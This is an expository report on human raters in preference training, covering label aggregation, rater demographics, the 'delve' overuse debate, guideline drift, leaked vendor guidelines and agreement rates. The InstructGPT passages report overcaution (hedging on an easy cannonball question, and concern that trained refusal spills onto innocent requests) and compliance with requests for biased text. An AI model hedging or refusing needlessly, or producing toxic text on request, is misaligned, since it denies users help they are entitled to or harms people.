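Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did, which the researchers take as a sign that disagreement carries information. The size of the training set can't be the main reason for this advantage, even though keeping every rating gave the models 5,475 ratings to learn from and majority vote gave them 1,761 labels. Averaging leaves one label per response, as majority vote does, yet it closes 0.071 of the 0.084 gap between majority vote and keeping everything. Size may still have had some effect, since the researchers don't report how many training pairs each method yielded. It could well explain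 the poor result for unanimous responses, because there were only about 260 of them.

A likelier reason for majority vote's weakness is that it ignores how strongly a rater objects. Suppose two raters disagree that a response is toxic and a third strongly agrees. The majority label is "disagree", while the average is "neutral". With three raters and five possible answers, there is often no majority, and the label is then one rater's answer picked at random. That would explain why majority vote did hardly better than using a single rater.

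The choice between averaging ratings and taking a majority vote, which a developer would normally make, changed toxicity by 0.071 in this experiment. That is about twice the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's.

### What earlier datasets recorded

Three earlier datasets helped establish that background might matter, and they differ in what raters looked at. PRISM, released in 2024, is the source of the comparison about South Africa's president. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, filled in a survey about themselves, then held their own conversations with 21 language models and scored the responses. This is close to how people use chatbots, but it makes group differences hard to interpret, because a group that gives lower scores may have harsher standards or may have asked about harder subjects. Ali and colleagues used fixed prompts to avoid this problem.

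DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) has the most controlled design. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) analyzed a version in which 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 items, so researchers can compare whole distributions of opinion on each item instead of two or three votes. The raters disagreed widely, with an alpha of 0.241, but Xu and colleagues found only a weak relationship between demographic characteristics and ratings, with race the strongest predictor. They suggest that the relationship is weak because judgments of harm are complex.

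Sap and colleagues (2022) asked raters about their beliefs as well as their identities. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) describes their corpus as 627 tweets rated from 1 to 5, with an average of about 5.5 raters each. More conservative raters, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call tweets in African American English toxic. These opposite differences could have cancelled out in an average over all tweets. The study covers toxicity labels for tweets, not preferences between chatbot answers, but it gives a reason to doubt that demographics are the best way to describe raters, since people of the same age, gender and race can hold quite different beliefs.

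### How well groups predict individuals

An experiment supports that doubt. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) took models that predict how each individual rater will label toxic content and added components specific to the rater's demographic group. This did not significantly improve the predictions. The fallacy in the title is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members.

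Orlikowski returned to the question in *Beyond Demographics* (2025), this time with large language models and the raters' gender, age, race and education. Training the models on these characteristics again made no significant difference to how well they predicted a person's ratings, but training them on that person's own past ratings helped by a relatively large margin.

This can happen even when the group difference is real. Suppose 40% of women and 35% of men would call a certain response toxic. The best guess for any rater, woman or man, is that they wouldn't. With equal numbers of women and men, that guess is right 62.5% of the time, whether or not the person guessing knows the rater's gender.

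However, a developer usually trains a model to learn the average of thousands of ratings, not to predict individual raters. If 53% of women and 48% of men prefer the longer of two answers, knowing a rater's gender barely helps predict their choice, but an all-female team would teach the model to prefer the longer answer and an all-male team the shorter one. Orlikowski's results are therefore compatible with those of Ali and colleagues, but do count against the common remedy of recruiting one or two people from each group to represent it. Alphas within each group were only between 0.33 and 0.44, so which two people are recruited could easily matter more than which group they come from.

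The group differences may also be small or absent for other kinds of judgment. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 550 raters for their preferences in 2,262 everyday dilemmas, with ten raters per dilemma. Each dilemma offers a choice between an action that expresses a trait (empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness or emotion regulation) and one that doesn't. In one, a manager who fears layoffs as much as the team does must choose between admitting the fear and hiding it. The researchers calculated how often each group chose the action expressing the trait.

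Women and men differed by at most two percentage points on each of the four traits, and raters from the United States and England differed by at most four. The largest gap between age groups was six points, on empathy, where raters under 35 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time and those aged 45 to 54 chose it 41%. Taubenfeld and colleagues describe the rates as consistent across groups, which seems fair for gender but slightly overstated for age.

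This is evidence against assuming that background matters everywhere, but it doesn't rule out some of what Ali and colleagues found. Taubenfeld and colleagues don't break down their results by ethnicity or politics, the two characteristics that affected ratings of emotional awareness. Most of their raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. The rates are also averages over hundreds of dilemmas, so two groups could prefer opposite actions in many of them and still have the same average. Similarly, a rater in Sap's study could be lenient about one kind of tweet and strict about another.

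Part of the dispute comes from researchers having tested demographics under different conditions. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, examined this with a set of about 50,000 comments that more than 11,000 raters had labeled for hate speech. They divided the data at random into training and test sets 1,400 times. Each time, they trained one classifier on the text alone and another on the text plus the rater's demographics, then compared how well the two predicted the labels of raters they had not seen. Demographics tended to help more under four conditions:

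- Raters agreed in the training data but disagreed in the test data.
- The labels included an "unclear" option, so that borderline cases stayed visible.
- There was more training data.
- The test raters' combinations of characteristics also appeared in training.

The first condition makes sense because a classifier can learn a group's habits more easily from clean examples, and those habits help only where the text alone doesn't determine the label. Even then the benefit was small. In one favorable case, a model designed to use rater demographics gained 1.28 points of AUC, an accuracy measure where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. In an unfavorable case, accuracy didn't change. When Cai and Zafarani shuffled the demographics among the raters, the classifier in the favorable case did slightly worse than with no demographics, so the gain came from a real link between the raters' demographics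 and their labels.

On a second dataset, of offensive comments, adding demographics raised one fine-tuned language model's AUC by 7.5 points, to 69.0. That is the strongest single result for demographics in the main comparison, but a different model given only the text scored 71.7. Giving the rater's demographics to a model that had not been fine-tuned made its predictions worse in five of six tests.

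Xu and colleagues are more optimistic. Their model sends each judgment through different internal components depending on the rater's characteristics. It did especially well on three datasets on toxicity, offensiveness and doctors' communication with patients, where raters disagreed a lot. But it also received information about the individual rater, so its success isn't due to demographics alone. On DICES, where background had little influence, it did worse than a language model fine-tuned on plain descriptions of the raters.

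These results make it hard to say in general how much a rater's background matters. It has some influence on judgments of offense and emotional tone, and perhaps very little on everyday advice. Even where it matters, it explains only a small part of why two raters disagree. A developer that balanced its workforce by gender and ethnicity would remove some skew from the average rating, but most of the disagreement would remain.

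### "Delve" and the raters' English

The best-known claim about raters' influence concerns their vocabulary. After ChatGPT appeared, readers noticed that it used certain words unusually often, especially "delve". A popular explanation was that developers had hired raters in Africa. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) quotes one version of this argument, which holds that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States, so workers who supplied examples in their own English would have produced a system that "writes slightly like an African". Rohit Aggarwal, a professor at the University of Utah, wondered in a widely shared LinkedIn post whether Nigerian raters might also explain ChatGPT's overly polite emails.

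The argument holds only if training on human feedback increases the use of these words, raters prefer them, and raters prefer them because of the English they speak. Tom Juzek and Zina Ward of Florida State University have tested the first two conditions. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), they found no evidence that the training data, the model's architecture or the choice of algorithm was a cause, though they suspected that some of these contribute. Their tests with Meta's Llama models were consistent with human feedback as a cause.

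In a follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared two versions of Llama 3.2, one from before and one from after the training phase that includes human feedback. They gave both versions the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the earlier version's text and 51.4 times in the later version's. "Underscore" went from 4.3 to 124.9. Of 32 words that other researchers had identified as typical of AI writing, 28 were more common after that phase. The phase also includes training on instructions, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of feedback, but Juzek and Ward know of no evidence that the other steps cause overuse.

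They then ran an experiment to see whether people like such words. They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them from Africa, and showed them pairs of abstracts of similar length and content. One abstract in each pair contained many of the words that had become more common, and the other contained few. After excluding careless participants, the researchers had 4,039 choices, 52.4% of which were for the abstract with more of those words. The preference is small but statistically significant.

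In principle, training can magnify such a slight preference into an eightyfold increase. A 52.4% preference corresponds to a lead of 0.096 points in a reward model's score. At the exact optimum of the training objective, a lead multiplies the odds of the favored text by e^(lead/β), where β is the penalty for departing from the starting model. The factor is about 120 with InstructGPT's β of 0.02, but only 2.6 with a β of 0.1. Real training may stop well short of the optimum, and these factors apply to whole abstracts, not single words. Still, they show that the strength of the habit depends heavily on β, which the developer picks, even if the raters supplied the preference.

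None of this shows that the raters' regional English is responsible. Juzek and Ward had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, so readers there might have shown the same preference. They also removed every text containing "delve" or 20 other notorious words, because participants might already have learned to dislike those words, so the experiment provides no evidence about "delve" itself. Participants chose the favored abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", perhaps because that word had begun to stand out too. Juzek and Ward write that research has not yet substantiated the idea that the overused words come from raters' dialects.

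They offer two other explanations. One is that raters tend to be young, and almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before language models arrived, so the models may have sped up an existing change. The other is that raters who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. This second explanation fits what raters report about time limits. If it is right, hurried raters would have taught the models much the same vocabulary whether they lived in Ohio or Lagos.

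The dialect story also has a downside for people who do write this way. If AI writing sounds like African English, the reverse is also true, and a Nigerian who uses "delve" in a business letter may look like someone who had a chatbot write it. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* criticizes this reasoning for implying that African English is legitimate only as long as it doesn't resemble AI writing.

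## How labeling guidelines are written, read and revised

Raters who share a background still disagree a great deal, which means much of their disagreement must come from something else. The guidelines are one likely source, because each rater has to turn a developer's written description of what it wants into a choice between two particular responses.

### From an aim to a choice

Developers usually start by stating their aim in a few words. OpenAI wanted InstructGPT's responses to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Raters can't rank two responses by those words alone, because the aims often conflict. If a user asks for a cruel poem about a colleague, the response that helps the user more also does more harm.

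So the developer adds rules. For the final evaluations of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues explained "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" with a list for each. Being helpful, for example, included answering the question the user meant to ask and not rambling. When the three conflicted, truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first. A rater should favor the more helpful response only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as a loan, therapy, or medical or legal advice. This rule is fairly precise, but a rater still has to decide what counts as "much more helpful" and whether a question about a sore knee is medical. For borderline cases, the researchers told raters to ask themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant, which leaves the decision to the rater's own judgment.

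Worked examples narrow the meaning of such words. Coyne notes that in an earlier project, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) gave raters written instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had made themselves. Raters can pick up preferences from these examples that the researchers never put into words, but they have to guess what the choices have in common. If the researchers mostly chose the shorter text, they may value brevity, or the longer texts may have contained more mistakes.

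Raters can ask about whatever remains unclear, as InstructGPT's raters did in their chat room. Each answer works as a new rule, at least for those who read it. But raters ask only when they notice a doubt, so two raters can interpret an instruction in opposite ways and never ask about it because each finds their own reading obvious.

The developer can compare raters' answers with its own. Usually researchers label a small set of items carefully, mix these "golden" items into everyone's work, and see how well each rater matches them. This catches a misreading only if it affects one of the golden items. For the rest of the data, the developer has to assume that a rater who passed the check reads the guidelines the same way everywhere.

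### What raters learn from examples

Examples can also teach things that the developer never intended. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 test sets for language understanding. Crowdworkers had written the questions after reading instructions that contained about eight examples on average. For each set of instructions, the researchers identified the most common pattern of wording in the examples. On average, 73% of the examples followed this pattern, as did 61% of the workers' questions. In one test set about how long events last, every example used "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions, although "for how much time" would have worked as well.

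To test whether the pattern was simply the natural way to ask such questions, Parmar and colleagues tried instructions without examples for two of the test sets, and the pattern became much less common. Adding more examples did not reliably prevent the pattern. In five test sets whose instructions had relatively many examples, workers used the pattern even more often than it appeared in the instructions.

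These workers wrote questions rather than comparing responses, so the percentages don't carry over to preference data. Raters choosing between A and B can't copy a phrase from the examples, but if the better response in every example happens to have a bulleted list, they could learn to favor lists. Because they would all share this bias, their agreement would hide it. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that researchers still needed to study how different instructions and rating interfaces affect the data and, in turn, the model.

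### InstructGPT's changing instructions

OpenAI's researchers revised the InstructGPT labeling instructions as they answered questions, fixed confusing or inconsistent passages and worked out what they wanted to measure. Early in the project, raters marked whether a response was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the response. They replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether a response contained violent content, denigrated a protected class or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Raters could answer most of these from the text in front of them, but the new questions left out harms that depend on who uses a response and for what.

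More importantly, the researchers told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about."

The researchers trained the model on an order of priorities that was not their own because putting harmlessness first would have required them to decide which requests the model should refuse. Risks differ between applications, and a model that learns to refuse may also refuse innocent requests, so they left the problem for later work. As a result, InstructGPT usually did what users asked even when it could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The raters were hardly to blame, since they had followed their instructions. Whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended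 depends on which set of instructions one takes to express that intent.

The excessive hedging described earlier is a subtler case because the researchers suspected that their instruction to reward epistemic humility had caused it, but still stood by that instruction. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed factors such as the cannonball's density, and offered outcomes ranging from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. Ouyang and colleagues thought the pumpkin would probably explode completely.

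If the instruction was to blame, it could have caused the hedging in two ways. Raters may have applied it too widely and rewarded hedging even on easy questions, which is the explanation the researchers had in mind. Or raters may have rewarded hedging only on hard questions, and the reward model then gave high scores to phrases like "there are many factors" wherever they appeared. A developer could test this by showing raters a plain and a hedged answer to the pumpkin question. If they prefer the hedged one, the problem is how they read the instruction; otherwise, it is how the reward model generalized from their choices. To confirm that the instruction was the cause, the developer would also need to collect some ratings without it.

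A worked example can limit an instruction like this. In the guidelines for the final evaluations, the researchers told raters that if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the response should correct the false premise rather than answer "It's not totally clear." A rater who had read this would know that sounding uncertain isn't always good, but not how to handle the pumpkin example.

### Anthropic's open-ended instructions

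Anthropic took a different approach the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit," because they wanted to test training techniques rather than define these words. In one task, workers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and chose the more harmful response. The researchers hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be worth about as much as a smaller dataset they had checked more closely.

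OpenAI had screened candidates partly for agreement with its researchers, while Bai and colleagues spot-checked how well workers wrote and how interesting their conversations were. When Bai and colleagues later compared their own choices with the workers', they matched about 63% of the time, well below the 75% that OpenAI had used as a soft cutoff.

But the contrast with OpenAI is smaller than "as they see fit" suggests. Workers on the helpfulness task could open a page of detailed instructions, which described a good assistant as one that helps the way a friend or an expert would. In one worked example, the researchers called a reply that quoted $317 for a flight from Dallas to Atlanta "a terrible response", because the assistant had no way of knowing the fare. In another, a user asked how to introduce a new dog to a cat, and the researchers marked the reply as dishonest because the assistant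 claimed to have a son named Cody who was good with animals. They also discussed difficult cases on Slack with about 30 regular workers. So workers received a lot of guidance on honesty, and had more freedom to decide what made an honest answer useful.

Even the explicit guidance had limited effect. Bai and colleagues warned workers that the assistant very often made up websites and that they should view any link with great suspicion. Workers still often preferred responses with links that didn't work, which they could have discovered by clicking. The researchers hadn't expected much fact-checking. About 80% of the data came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who were paid by the task, so they earned nothing extra for testing links.

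Golden labels did not suit this project because workers held open-ended conversations, so no two judged the same responses. The researchers tried having workers review one another's choices, but workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores because their choices were harder. A developer that dismissed people for low scores would have lost some of its most valuable raters. The researchers also updated the models frequently, which changed the responses workers had to compare.

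### Three kinds of drift

When ratings shift over the course of a project, people often call it drift, but the word covers three different things.

| What happens | How a developer can detect it |
|---|---|
| The text of the guidelines changes | Keep dated versions, and have raters judge the same items under the old text and the new |
| The same rater comes to read the text differently | Slip items back into the rater's queue later, unannounced, and see whether the answers move in one direction |
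| Different raters read the text differently from the start | Give several raters the same items before they receive any feedback, and ask for their reasons |

Replacing raters can look like drift. If a vendor replaces half its raters in March, the average rating may move that month even though the guidelines are the same and no individual rater has started judging differently.

Changes to the text of the guidelines are the easiest to trace, if someone keeps a record. *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of labeled terms from medical papers on prion diseases, includes a list of its guideline changes. Annotators did not label "brain" as an anatomical location or "death" as a complication under the first guidelines, but they did under the final ones. The team then updated the older labels to match the final rules. Preference data is much harder to update. A record that a rater chose A over B doesn't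 show what they would have chosen under a different rule, so the developer would have to pay for the comparison again.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) is the best-known account of why a single rater's reading of criteria changes. Shankar and colleagues asked nine people who build products with language models to grade a model's attempts to pick out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of errors they hadn't thought of, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them, for example, required the extracted entities to be proper nouns. They first failed any output with even one exception, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

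Shankar and colleagues use the term criteria drift for the way people's criteria change as they grade outputs. They describe it as a catch-22, since people need criteria to grade but discover their criteria by grading. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades. The participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, but the researchers doubt that their criteria would have settled with more time, because the participants were adapting them to the model's outputs, and a new model would produce different ones.

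The participants were also free to change their criteria because they had chosen them. A paid rater works under someone else's guidelines and officially can't change them. But after seeing five hundred responses, a rater will probably have a different idea of what counts as a bad one than on the first day, and if their standard loosens from "all" to "most", the developer won't hear about it.

Hidden repeats can reveal whether an annotator's standard has changed, but it takes a lot of them. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this: The rise of antithesis in NLP papers* (2026), two annotators labeled examples of antithesis, with "annoying" as one of the labels. Each unknowingly labeled 80 items twice. The first gave the same label 61 times and the second 67 times. The first changed to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which looks like ordinary wavering.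 The second changed to "annoying" twice and never away from it. Between two batches labeled on different days, this annotator's use of "annoying" for items from recent papers also rose from 5.6% to 10.0%. That looks more like a change in standard, but two changes will point in the same direction half the time by chance. At least six changes, all in the same direction, would be needed to reach significance on a standard test.

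Raters may change their labels because they have learned from the work. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), raters identified techniques of social influence in texts and later labeled the same texts again. Their new labels often differed from their old ones, but the paper points out that perfect consistency would have meant they had learned nothing. One way to tell learning from random change is to check whether raters come to agree more with one another. Agreement rose slightly among experts but not among non-experts.

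Raters may also have had no settled reading. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often form preferences on the spot from cues in the question, especially about values. In two RLHF datasets, they found that raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so it would not average out.

All nine of Shankar's participants had a criterion that ruled out hashtags. One took it to mean that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the model shouldn't list Nike at all. Another wanted Nike listed without the symbol. Both could have agreed to the same written guideline. The software checked outputs for the "#" character, which matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. The first participant arrived at the stricter reading only after grading several outputs. Without a record of how each person initially read the rule, nobody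 could tell whether their readings differed from the start or diverged during grading.

### What leaked guidelines asked of raters

OpenAI and Anthropic published parts of their 2022 guidelines. Much of what the public knows about newer guidelines comes from leaks, which show a few pages of much larger collections.

Vendors caused some leaks themselves. Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, describes a Business Insider investigation which found that Scale AI had kept confidential training materials for Meta, Google and xAI in publicly accessible Google Docs. Business Insider reported that these included at least seven Google manuals with recommendations for improving the chatbot then called Bard. Outsiders could also edit some of the files, so in principle they could have changed the rules without the developer or the vendor knowing.

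Some raters get their first clear description of the job from the guidelines. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer in Texas, accepted work as a "writing analyst" in 2024 and expected to write. She learned on her first day that she would be rating and moderating AI output, including Gemini's summaries of meeting notes and chats, according to a Guardian report reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025).

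The xAI documents are the most openly political. BusinessGhana's *Inside Grok's war on woke* republishes a Business Insider report based on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. In a training document, xAI told its raters, whom it calls tutors, to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in answers from its chatbot, Grok. Sample prompts included questions about whether it is possible to be racist against white people and whether it would be OK to misgender Caitlyn Jenner to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

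The document defined wokeness as being "aware of and actively attentive to important societal facts and issues". Taken literally, that is something most people would want from a chatbot. A tutor could tell from the context that xAI meant it as a fault, but the definition doesn't specify where attention to facts becomes ideology. Two tutors who wanted to please the company could easily draw that line in different places. The document makes the company's general direction much clearer than most guidelines do, but it specifies individual decisions no better.

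Two leaks from Surge AI, a vendor whose workers have helped train Anthropic's Claude, raise the question of who writes the rules. Futurism describes safety guidelines, last updated in July 2024, that the magazine Inc. had found. They covered topics including medical advice, hate speech, violence and sexually explicit content. Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and purely for internal research. If so, raters may never have had to follow it.

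The other document was a spreadsheet of websites that Surge's workers should use or avoid while fine-tuning Anthropic's models. beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI* quotes Business Insider's report that the approved sources included Bloomberg, Harvard University and the New England Journal of Medicine, while the banned ones included the New York Times and Reddit. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports that the spreadsheet was in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider alerted the company. Anthropic said that Surge had created the list without its involvement and that it hadn't known about it. Surge may have had sensible reasons for each entry, but if Anthropic's account is right, the vendor, rather than the developer or the individual raters, decided which sources the models should learn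 from.

### Whether tighter guidelines would help

Much of this disagreement looks fixable. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) examines a task in which raters decide whether one sentence follows from another, and it distinguishes disagreement caused by ambiguous sentences from disagreement caused by inadequate guidelines. When raters disagree because nobody defined a term or covered an edge case, the fault lies in the design of the task, and clearer instructions can often correct it. Clear instructions seem to help with preference data too. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a set of reward models, found that performance improved substantially with well-structured, verified data and clear rules for raters. Yet even its trained raters kept encountering pairs that were ambiguous, subjective or dependent on context.

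*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes labeling guidelines about as tight as any yet written. At Cisco, Berlin and Swanda wrote long definitions for categories of harmful conversation. The harassment definition runs to more than 300 lines, with decision rules, exceptions and worked examples. They gave the same documents to human raters and language models, then counted how often three raters of each kind were not unanimous about a user's intent.

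| Category | Three people | Three language models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Nonviolent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

For nonviolent crime, which ranges from copyright infringement to making drugs, three people with a very detailed definition still disagreed on almost a third of the conversations. Berlin and Swanda looked at cases where most people gave a different answer from most models. They found that people often filed a conversation under a neighboring category, even though more than one could apply. Raters also reacted to alarming words, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the rules. The researchers argue that people fall back on intuition because nobody can keep such a long document in mind. That is plausible, but all the human raters had the long version, so the experiment doesn't show how they would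 have done with a short one.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 24.1 of every 1,000 real conversations when given a one-paragraph definition, but in only 1.0 when given the full document. This strongly supports the view that missing rules cause much of the disagreement, at least among readers who can apply every line.

Three leading models still disagreed 191 times across the categories. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they found that most cases were ambiguous and that each model had cited a different provision of the same document. For example, a slur might appear in a lesson about slurs, where one rule required the model to flag it and another allowed it. A person could settle such a case only by using their own idea of how suspicious to be of the user. Berlin and Swanda had tried to prevent this with a setting for how cautious to be, but models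 given the same setting still resolved the same case differently.

This problem of combining rules is worse when the rules are short. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract lists of principles from three preference datasets, including PRISM, and then applied each list in two ways. In one, a model read all the principles and chose the better response. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority won. The two methods chose the same response only 73% of the time, and 78% after the researchers improved the principles. Neither reproduced the original human choices very well, so carefully written guidelines might do better. But a list of principles doesn't include instructions for weighing them, so whoever applies the list has to supply the weights.

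Developers' published rules have similar gaps. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports contradictions and ambiguous passages in the Model Spec, OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave. In one scenario, OpenAI's models gave very different answers that all complied with the document. In another, the researchers couldn't tell whether the answers complied.

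A developer can respond to each such case by adding a ruling, as Berlin and Swanda do. But after each addition, older labels no longer match the guidelines and human raters have to learn the new version. Berlin and Swanda cite the cost of this retraining as a reason to have models do the labeling. Some disagreement, however, is not caused by a missing rule. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which raters continued to disagree about whether one sentence followed from another, even when the researchers collected more judgments and gave raters more context.

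As a project goes on, preference raters also tend to see more cases that the rules don't decide. Early on, one response often breaks an obvious rule and the choice is easy. As the model learns the rules, both responses follow them more often, and the rater has to choose on other grounds. Bai and colleagues saw something similar at Anthropic, where choosing between responses became harder as the conversations became more sophisticated.

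## How often raters agree with each other and with themselves

Agreement rates for preference data usually fall between 60% and 80%, compared with 50% for random choices. Papers often compare these rates, although the rates come from different people judging different material. Ouyang and colleagues measured how often InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another. Two years earlier, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had trained a model to summarize Reddit posts and also checked how often researchers agreed. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic compared their own choices with their raters' choices.

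| Project | People compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Raters who produced the training data, with one another | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Held-out raters, with one another | 77.3% |
| Summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Researchers, with one another | 73% |
| Summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Raters, with researchers | 77% |
| Summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Raters, with one another | 72% |
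| Anthropic's assistant (Bai and colleagues) | Researchers, with raters | About 63% |

The last figure measures how often Anthropic's raters chose as its researchers did, although *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives it as agreement among the raters. Bai and colleagues called it poor. It rests on only about 320 comparisons, and they suspected these were unusually hard, because their reward model also did several points worse on them than on the full test set. But the dataset already left out every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference, so many of the closest calls were gone.

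Ouyang and colleagues described their rates as "quite high" for such a complex task. Raters disagreed on more than one choice in four, so the description makes sense only in comparison with earlier results. Ouyang and colleagues compared their rates with the 73% agreement among researchers on the summarization project, who had designed a narrower task themselves and agreed no more often. Raters had done much worse in an earlier project by Ziegler and colleagues. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recounts that people in that project chose among four texts, so chance agreement was 25%. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with their raters only 38% or 46%, depending on the task.

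Kappa makes the two projects easier to compare. If people use all the options equally often, 60% agreement on four options is a kappa of 0.47, and 73% on two options is 0.46, so the researchers agreed with each other no more than before. But agreement between raters and researchers rose from a kappa of 0.17 or 0.28 to 0.54. "Quite high" therefore means that paid raters now agreed with the researchers who wrote their instructions about as well as those researchers agreed with each other.

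InstructGPT's held-out raters, an extra group that OpenAI hired without a screening test, agreed with one another more often than the screened raters did. The gap was 4.7 points, more than twice the combined margin of error. So the screening test, which favored people who agreed with the researchers, can't be what lifted agreement above 70%. The held-out raters may have had easier pairs to compare rather than a clearer idea of a good answer. The screened raters mostly ranked answers from similar versions of one model, while OpenAI hired the held-out raters to compare finished models, whose answers probably differed more. These rates measure agreement only within each group. The evidence that the two groups agreed with each other is a separate finding that both preferred the same models.

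Difficulty alone can produce a gap of that size. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient raters on the easiest. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, used only raters who had judged at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly. Their agreement still averaged only 67.0% and varied from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven kinds of task.

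Agreement also depends on the question raters are asked. The student raters for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreed 70% of the time on which response was more helpful and 86% on which was less harmful. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), one group of raters agreed 84% of the time on whether a response was acceptable, but 72% on which of two responses was better. If they accepted most responses, they would often agree by chance, which may explain part of the difference. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 people scored 900 chatbot responses. Krippendorff's alpha between each person's score and the average of the others' was 0.320, even though the study included attention checks.

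### Why a rate doesn't reveal its cause

Two raters could agree 73% of the time under different patterns of disagreement. Raters might split 84 to 16 on every pair of responses, so that two picked at random either both side with the majority or both side with the minority about 73% of the time: 0.84 × 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.16 ≈ 0.73. Or raters might be unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 54%, where two of them agree half the time: 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73.

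These situations call for different responses from a developer. In the first, every pair has a clear favorite, which more raters per pair would reveal. In the second, nearly half the data is perfectly reliable, and the rest has no majority preference that more raters could reveal.

Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement with researchers about summaries rose from 72% to 77% when they used the majority choice of three raters instead of a single rater's choice. It should have risen to about 78% if every pair had the same lopsided split and researchers split the way raters do, and not at all if all the disagreement came from evenly divided pairs. So in most of the disputed pairs, raters seem to have tended to prefer one summary. That may be less true of open-ended chat, where people ask for more varied things.

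The 16% who choose the less popular response may have made a mistake, or they may prefer it. A developer would have to show the same person the same pair again to find out.

| What lies behind the choices | Two raters agree | One rater agrees with an earlier choice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers the same response, but picks the other by mistake 16% of the time | 73% | 73% |
| On every pair, 16% of raters firmly prefer the less popular response | 73% | 100% |
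| Raters are unanimous on 46% of pairs and form two firm, equal camps on the rest | 73% | 100% |
| Raters are unanimous on 46% of pairs and have no preference on the rest, so they guess | 73% | 73% |

The usual agreement rate is the same in all four rows. Asking raters the same question again separates firm tastes from mistakes and guesses, but someone has to look at what the raters were judging to tell a mistake from a guess.

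### What raters split over

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines disagreement between raters in two datasets whose creators had kept each rater's individual judgments. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four raters from a pool of 189 people recruited through Prolific judged each pair, saying which response was better and whether the difference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five raters from a pool of roughly 1,000 Americans recruited through Scale AI. These raters scored each response separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues used the difference between the scores as the preference. The public release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues put them back.

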